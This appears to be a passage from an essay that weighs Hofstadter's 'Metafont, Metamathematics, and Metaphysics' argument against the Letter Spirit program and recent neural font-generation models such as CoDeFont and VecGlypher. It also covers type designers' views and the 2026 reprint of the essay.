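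That is a sensible result, but the program reached it very differently from the planned t. It turned down the importance of style, a setting Rehling called a "knob", and kept drawing from scratch, without working out why the square versions had failed or looking for a related idea to try.

### How good were the alphabets?

The most favourable summary is in *Letter Spirit*, Rehling and Hofstadter's later paper on the finished program. They gave the program five letters from each of five gridfonts and had it design the other 105 letters. All but about five were easy to recognize, and roughly 30% were identical to the human designer's versions. They judged the output to be "of moderate, although not excellent, quality".

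That verdict is their own. They declined to compare the program with people quantitatively because, they argued, such comparisons are misleading for artistic work. The thesis does contain scores for each alphabet, but the scores come from the program's own Examiner and Adjudicator, and Rehling joked about the risk of "letting the inmates run the asylum".

The number of exact matches with the human designer's letters is a more independent measure. In Rehling's main test, which used fifteen gridfonts, 69 of the 315 new letters (22%) matched. The program matched 10 of 21 letters in Standard Square but only 1 of 21 in each of three stranger alphabets. This measure is too strict, because a different letter can be just as good. But Rehling had started with 23 gridfonts and left out the eight that the Examiner could not read reliably, so the test omitted the styles the program was most likely to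 fail on.

A careful person would easily have avoided some of Letter Spirit's failures. It drew a tall d in an alphabet whose other upright strokes were short, and it often gave i and j different dots. Rehling let one run continue for 3,000 attempts, which took about two weeks, but the program's score for its own work was almost the same as after 300.

Rehling also had the program design twenty alphabets with no sample letters. Rehling and Hofstadter described such alphabets as usually coherent in style, but according to the thesis, 17 of the 20 runs never reached a coherent style. One of the three better alphabets resembled Shorts, a human-designed gridfont with short strokes.

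These runs are also the best place to look for the taste that Hofstadter had predicted. Fourteen of the twenty alphabets had the same o, a square with one corner cut off, although nobody had given the program that shape as a model. This was probably a drawing habit rather than a preference, because the Adjudicator's style scores are nearly uniform until the program has at least two letters to compare.

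### What the programmers supplied

Letter Spirit's programmers supplied much of its knowledge of letters. Rehling explained that they wrote in the roles and the ways of combining them into letters, and that the program could not invent a new way of dividing up a letter. They also fixed the set of rules a style could follow. Rehling estimated that the program had a few thousand parameters, counting the weights attached to the norms, and this was far too many for him to test each one as a model of human thought.

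The 28 parameters in Knuth's Computer Modern determine the shape of a letter directly, while most of Letter Spirit's parameters help to score shapes, so one setting is compatible with many different a's. Even so, the program can represent only the kinds of style that its programmers provided for. It can't capture the crossing curves of Intersect, for example, because its rules can forbid diagonals or certain angles but can't require two curves to cross. Hofstadter had used Shatter to make the same objection to Metafont.

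Hofstadter had always expected any finite program to miss some possibilities. The greater problem for the 1993 claim is that the finished program lacked the Imaginer, the module that was supposed to play with concepts. It would have suggested new ways to think of a letter, such as treating an x as two angle brackets that touch instead of two lines that cross. Without it, Letter Spirit could not properly test whether flexible concepts are enough for creativity.

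Much of the program's success came from making many attempts and keeping the best. The Drafter's first attempts were often poor, and Rehling credited repeated review and revision with improving them. He suggested that a future version include an Imaginer and repair the faulty part of a letter instead of redrawing the whole letter. Rehling and Hofstadter described the project's goal more cautiously than the 1993 paper had, as identifying mechanisms sufficient for "a semblance of creative behavior".

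## Do today's font-generating models answer Hofstadter's argument?

Many websites now use variable fonts. A variable font is a single file that holds two or more complete designs, called masters, and lets software compute the styles between them, so a reader can make the type gradually bolder with a slider. In *Automation and Artificial Intelligence in the Type Design Process*, Savoie, Bernau and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to the 1970s, the same decade as Metafont, when the firm URW's Ikarus software interpolated between letter shapes. Adobe and Apple gave font users the same ability in the 1990s. The present format dates from 2016 and, like the earlier systems, relies on people to draw the masters.

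An outline font stores each letter as a list of points joined by lines and curves. To make a style that lies a fraction *t* of the way from one master to another, the software takes each point in turn and computes

new point = (1 − *t*) × point in first master + *t* × point in second master.

If a stem is 80 units wide in the light master and 160 in the bold one, it is 100 units wide a quarter of the way from light to bold. The formula pairs each point in one master with a point in the other, so both masters must have the same number of points, in the same order, grouped into the same number of closed outlines.

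A bad pairing of points ruins the result even when the shapes are identical. Suppose both masters contain the same square dot, but one list of points starts at the bottom left corner and the other at the top right. The software pairs each corner with the one diagonally opposite, so halfway between the masters all four points meet in the centre and the dot vanishes. Savoie and colleagues mention that young designers at the Font Bureau, an American type company, used to prepare typefaces for interpolation as part of their job, and that many designers now use a program called Prepolator to help with this work.

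Hofstadter described this problem using the example of the animated animals. A variable font is a joint parametrization that works because somebody drew the masters to match. Its file includes a bold style because a designer put it there, which agrees with Hofstadter's claim that the parameters of one typeface do not contain another. His point about missing crossbars also has an exact counterpart in variable fonts. An ordinary A has a second outline around its enclosed triangle, which has no match in an A without a crossbar because that A encloses nothing.

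Typograph, which Petzold reviewed in *Typograph Font Generator Review* (2026), builds a custom font from a template or a written prompt. Its co-founder Viktor Persson told Savoie and colleagues in June 2025 that a chat program interpreted the prompt, and that the service then blended and interpolated existing typeface models by conventional means. By that description, Typograph was selling something close to Knuth's font a quarter of the way between two others, with a chatbot setting the parameters.

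### Completing an alphabet from one letter

Learned font models are neural networks trained on existing fonts. Researchers usually give them the same task as Letter Spirit, completing an alphabet from a few sample letters. In 2016 Shumeet Baluja, a researcher at Google, trained a network to do this from four letters. *CoDeFont* (Chakraborty, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that needs only one.

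CoDeFont takes two pictures as input, one of a letter in the style to be copied, say an R, and one of the wanted letter, say an A, in a standard font. One part of the network reduces the R to a list of 64 numbers for its style, and another reduces the A to a list of 64 numbers for its identity as a letter. A third part turns the two lists into a new picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

During training, the program compares its picture with the real A from that font and adjusts 73.5 million internal weights to reduce the difference. It also moves the style lists of letters from the same font closer together and those from different fonts further apart, and does the equivalent for identity. At the same time, a second network learns to tell real letters from generated ones, and the program learns to produce letters that this network classifies as real.

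Chakraborty and colleagues measured the separation with a score, from −1 to 1, of how well items cluster by a label. The style lists scored 0.695 when grouped by font and −0.055 when grouped by letter. The identity lists scored 0.999 by letter and −0.017 by font. So the network largely separates "letter" from "spirit", at least for the fonts in that analysis. Hofstadter's program would have had to find the letter's identity in its roles, whereas CoDeFont receives a plain drawing of the letter.

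The data were 811 Latin fonts with 52 letters each, with a tenth used for testing. In a separate comparison, 78 people saw a real letter beside six systems' attempts at it and picked the closest. For Latin letters, they chose CoDeFont's version 65% of the time, though they saw only five Latin characters.

CoDeFont's average pixel error, where 0 means a perfect copy, was 0.028 on fonts used in its training and 0.069 on new ones. Five older systems scored between 0.075 and 0.098 on the new fonts and hardly any better on the training fonts. CoDeFont's lead is therefore mostly on fonts it was trained on. Hofstadter's argument concerns new fonts, where CoDeFont improves only slightly on the best older system.

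### Letters written as text

A computer can also store an outline as text commands, such as "move to this point" and "draw a curve to that one". *VecGlypher* (Huang, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) trained language models at Meta to write these commands. A user names the letter wanted and supplies either one to eight sample letters or descriptions such as "vintage", "brush" and "cute". The model then writes the outline piece by piece, with coordinates to a tenth of a unit, at 1,000 units to the em.

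Huang and colleagues first trained the model on 37,926 fonts from the marketplace Envato, whose descriptions are often marketing phrases, and then on Google Fonts, a smaller collection with descriptions by experts. They tested it on 120 Google font families held out of training. They used another AI model to read the letters and compared its accuracy on the generated letters with its accuracy on the real ones.

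| System | Input | Recognition, relative to real letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VecGlypher (27 billion parameters) | Sample letters | 99.1 |
| DualVector (earlier specialized system) | Sample letters | 49.2 |
| DeepVecFont-v2 (earlier specialized system) | Sample letters | 37.9 |
| VecGlypher (27 billion parameters) | Descriptions | 100.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Descriptions | 46.7 |
| GPT-5 | Descriptions | 44.0 |

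A score above 100 means the reader did slightly better on the generated letters than on the real ones. The general chatbots in the table date from 2025, and their successors may do much better. Huang and colleagues blamed the chatbots' failures on a lack of letter outlines in their training data. *DesigNet* (2026) reports a similar advance on the earlier systems, with a model that draws all 52 letters as outlines from one sample and outperforms DeepVecFont-v2 on the main measures.

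### What the filters took out

These scores come from a selected set of typefaces. Before training, Huang and colleagues discarded the 10% of fonts with the longest outlines. They then had an AI model, the same one that later scored the test, read the letters "GgAa" in each remaining font. They dropped fonts that the model misread or classified as ambiguous, along with fonts whose capitals and lowercase letters look alike. This second step removed 25,719 of the remaining 65,216 Envato fonts, or 39%, but only 148 of 2,645 fonts in the Google collection, which supplied the test.

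The filters were sensible, since very long outlines are often malformed and make training unstable. But they are likely to exclude typefaces like Magnificat, with its curling strokes. Rehling's test of Letter Spirit had the same weakness, because he left out the gridfonts that his Examiner could not read.

Other recent work suggests that strange styles are still the hard part. In *DRG-Font*, an earlier paper from the CoDeFont group, Chakraborty, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing methods often lose the local details of a complex style when they have only a few samples. *Beyond Patches* (2026) reports that a model working from two sample pictures drifted noticeably "toward generic shapes", and that adding a written description of the style helped. *Few-Part-Shot Font Generation* (2025) builds A to Z from fragments of letters rather than whole letters. A single well-chosen fragment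 can be enough for a good likeness, but many single fragments produce inconsistent alphabets.

Today's font-generating models do what Letter Spirit attempted, and do it far better, on real typefaces with curves and serifs. But they are least reliable on the typefaces Hofstadter based his argument on.

### Halfway between Magnificat and Stop

Hofstadter challenged his readers to imagine a font halfway between Magnificat and Stop. With a model like CoDeFont, someone can produce a candidate by averaging the two fonts' lists of style numbers and turning the result into a picture, without pairing any points by hand. Because the picture is made of dots, an enclosed space can shrink and close between one font and the other, which the outlines of a variable font don't allow. Hofstadter had said that no recipe for interpolation worked in general, but this one at least runs on any pair of fonts.

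Neither Chakraborty's team nor Huang's tested whether every intermediate picture is a legible letter. Training rewards a network for reproducing existing fonts, but it offers no direct guidance about a font halfway between two of them, because there is no correct answer to compare with. Researchers could test legibility by choosing pairs of very different typefaces, generating twenty steps between each pair and asking people to read the results.

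Even a perfect score would not quite meet the challenge, because a model could go from Magnificat to a plain sans-serif and then to Stop, producing a readable A at every step without really blending the two. This is a realistic worry, given the drift toward generic shapes in *Beyond Patches*. A proper test would also need people to judge whether the intermediate letters resemble both Magnificat and Stop.

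### Are 64 learned numbers "knobs"?

Hofstadter's second claim was that no fixed list of geometric features covers every A. His supporters can point out that engineers made progress by dropping such lists, which he had called absurd. Knuth could say what each of his 28 parameters did, but nobody assigned a meaning to any of CoDeFont's 64 style numbers, and perhaps none corresponds to a serif or a crossbar. The newer models still do poorly on designs unlike those in their training data.

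The case against Hofstadter starts from his own definition of the mathematization of categories, which requires only a finite number of knobs. He wrote that even "new families of knobs" would always leave something out. Sixty-four numbers are a finite list, and varying them produces recognizable letters in typefaces that no programmer had in mind. The number of knobs also doesn't seem to limit the model. When Chakraborty and colleagues tested style and identity lists of different lengths on Bengali fonts, 64 numbers worked best, while 512 almost doubled the error.

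The more the argument rests on Shatter, the stronger the case against Hofstadter seems, because with a learned model no one has to think of breakage in advance. If the sample letter is broken, the model only has to detect the breakage and carry it over to other letters, which it may be able to do if its training included enough damaged or fragmented type. Hofstadter's objection then becomes a question of how far a model can generalize from its examples, which experiments can answer.

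VecGlypher's test on unseen families comes close to the experiment Hofstadter suggested in his dispute with Sampson over book faces. The result supports Sampson's position, at least for the fairly regular designs that passed the filters.

### Can a test find the missing A's?

The third claim was that no finite entity can produce every A and nothing else. To show in practice that one model misses one A, a researcher could search for the style numbers that bring CoDeFont's output closest to the A in Shatter, then ask people whether the result still looks shattered.

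Counting the images CoDeFont can produce gives a broader but less useful answer. If a computer stores each of the 64 style numbers in 32 bits, the model can draw at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ versions of any one letter. A 64 × 64 grid of black or white dots allows 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ pictures, so the model must miss nearly all of them. But nearly all of these pictures are specks, and the count does not show whether any picture the model misses is an A.

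Like other language models, VecGlypher gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible next piece of text. If it chose at random according to those probabilities, it could eventually write any outline up to its maximum length, including every A and every shape that isn't an A. It would then be complete but inconsistent, like Hofstadter's program that prints all patterns of dots. Huang and colleagues instead had it always choose the most likely next piece, which keeps the letters legible but produces only one outline for each prompt. Hofstadter's two requirements still conflict, though users can now choose between them with a setting.

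AI readers can now do the screening that Hofstadter in 1982 thought very hard to program, at least for ordinary letters. They are less helpful with ambiguous ones. Huang and colleagues used theirs to discard ambiguous letters, whereas Hofstadter thought such letters revealed the most about the category.

No experiment can prove that every finite model will miss some A's. If one model misses an A, engineers can add it to the next model's training data, and nobody can test a model on A's that designers haven't invented yet.

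### What type designers think

Savoie and colleagues, most of them at the Lausanne art school ECAL, surveyed the type design profession in February and March 2025. Of the 157 participants, 123 finished the questionnaire, and most lived in Europe or the United States. Thirty-one percent used AI tools in their type design work, mainly for side tasks such as writing code, translating and preparing test documents. Only 19% had seen a convincing use of AI in the field.

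Only 9% said they were very or extremely likely to let AI draft the basic alphabet, and 22% would give that job to conventional, rule-based software, so part of the resistance is to automation in general. Many participants said that they enjoyed drawing most. Participants were much happier to hand over kerning, the adjustment of space between particular pairs of letters. Forty-four of them named it as the task they would most readily delegate to AI. These answers are good evidence of what designers want but weaker evidence of what a model can do, particularly as no AI product for drawing typefaces was then on the market.

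In 2025 the type company Monotype announced a project with the foundry Blaze Type in which AI completed character sets from a limited number of letters. Savoie and colleagues thought the shapes were better than those from earlier attempts. Emilios Theofanous of Monotype told them that the tool was only for internal exploration and had been trained only on Monotype's own designs. The company says it owns more than 150,000 fonts.

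This had changed by November 2026. In Sixth Tone's *Writing on the Wall?* (2026), Liu Yuli describes how OpenAI's Image 2.0 surprised designers that year by producing documents with long, accurate passages of text in several languages. Liu judged the results worse than professional work but "just fine" for someone making a poster.

Liu also reports that Chinese foundries have used AI internally for years. A Chinese typeface often needs about 7,000 characters. The lead designer draws several hundred, a model extends the style to the rest, and people correct the results. This is Letter Spirit's task on an industrial scale, except that people still supply the judgment. *Stroke Modeling Enables Vectorized Character Generation with Large Vectorized Glyph Model* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to build Chinese characters one stroke at a time. Strokes recur across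 characters much as Hofstadter's roles recur across letters, although roles are defined by function rather than shape.

Foley reported in *This free font "poisons" AI* (July 2026) that some type designers had released ShieldFont, a free typeface meant to pollute unauthorized AI training.

### The essay's second life

*Visible Language* reprinted Hofstadter's essay in April 2026. Mike Zender, who teaches design at the University of Cincinnati, asked for the reprint because he thought the essay was directly relevant to current AI. In his introduction, *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, Zender (2026) takes the essay to show that machines are "limited by being… machines". He argues that a machine starts from a narrow set of assumptions, which may exclude what matters most.

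One sentence in the essay partly supports Zender. Hofstadter wrote that people will always invent variations that a finite set of parameters does not cover. But he applied this limit to living creatures as well as mechanisms, and he said that a program to design typefaces was possible and would have a taste of its own. Zender treats an argument about fixed lists of parameters as one about machines in general.

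Zender does not hold to it consistently either. He suggests that someone might build an AI typeface generator from the interaction of basic visual features, including horizontals, diagonals, and open and closed forms. This is an odd lesson to take from Hofstadter, who used the page of 56 A's to argue that "open" and "closed" do not define the letter. Zender is more persuasive when he says that Knuth avoided the question of what an A is by supplying the pen stroke himself. The same criticism applies to CoDeFont, which starts from a plain A that somebody else has drawn.

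Hofstadter encouraged the reprint but did not add any new comment on font models to it. His book on lettering, *Ambigrammia* (2025), collects hundreds of his ambigrams, pieces of writing designed to be read in more than one way.

Hofstadter has spoken about AI mainly in connection with language. In a 2023 podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said large language models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. He had once expected computers to take hundreds of years to come near the human mind, and he had not thought a network that passes signals in only one direction could produce deep thinking. He said the prospect of machines overtaking people frightened and depressed him.

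He was much less impressed by a text in which GPT-4, imitating his voice, explained why he had written his most famous book. In "Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI", published in *The Atlantic* in July 2023, he described the text as generic and quite unlike his own account, which he then gave. He could fear what such systems will become and still dislike what one of them wrote. He presented neither the fear nor the criticism as a revision of his views on letterforms.
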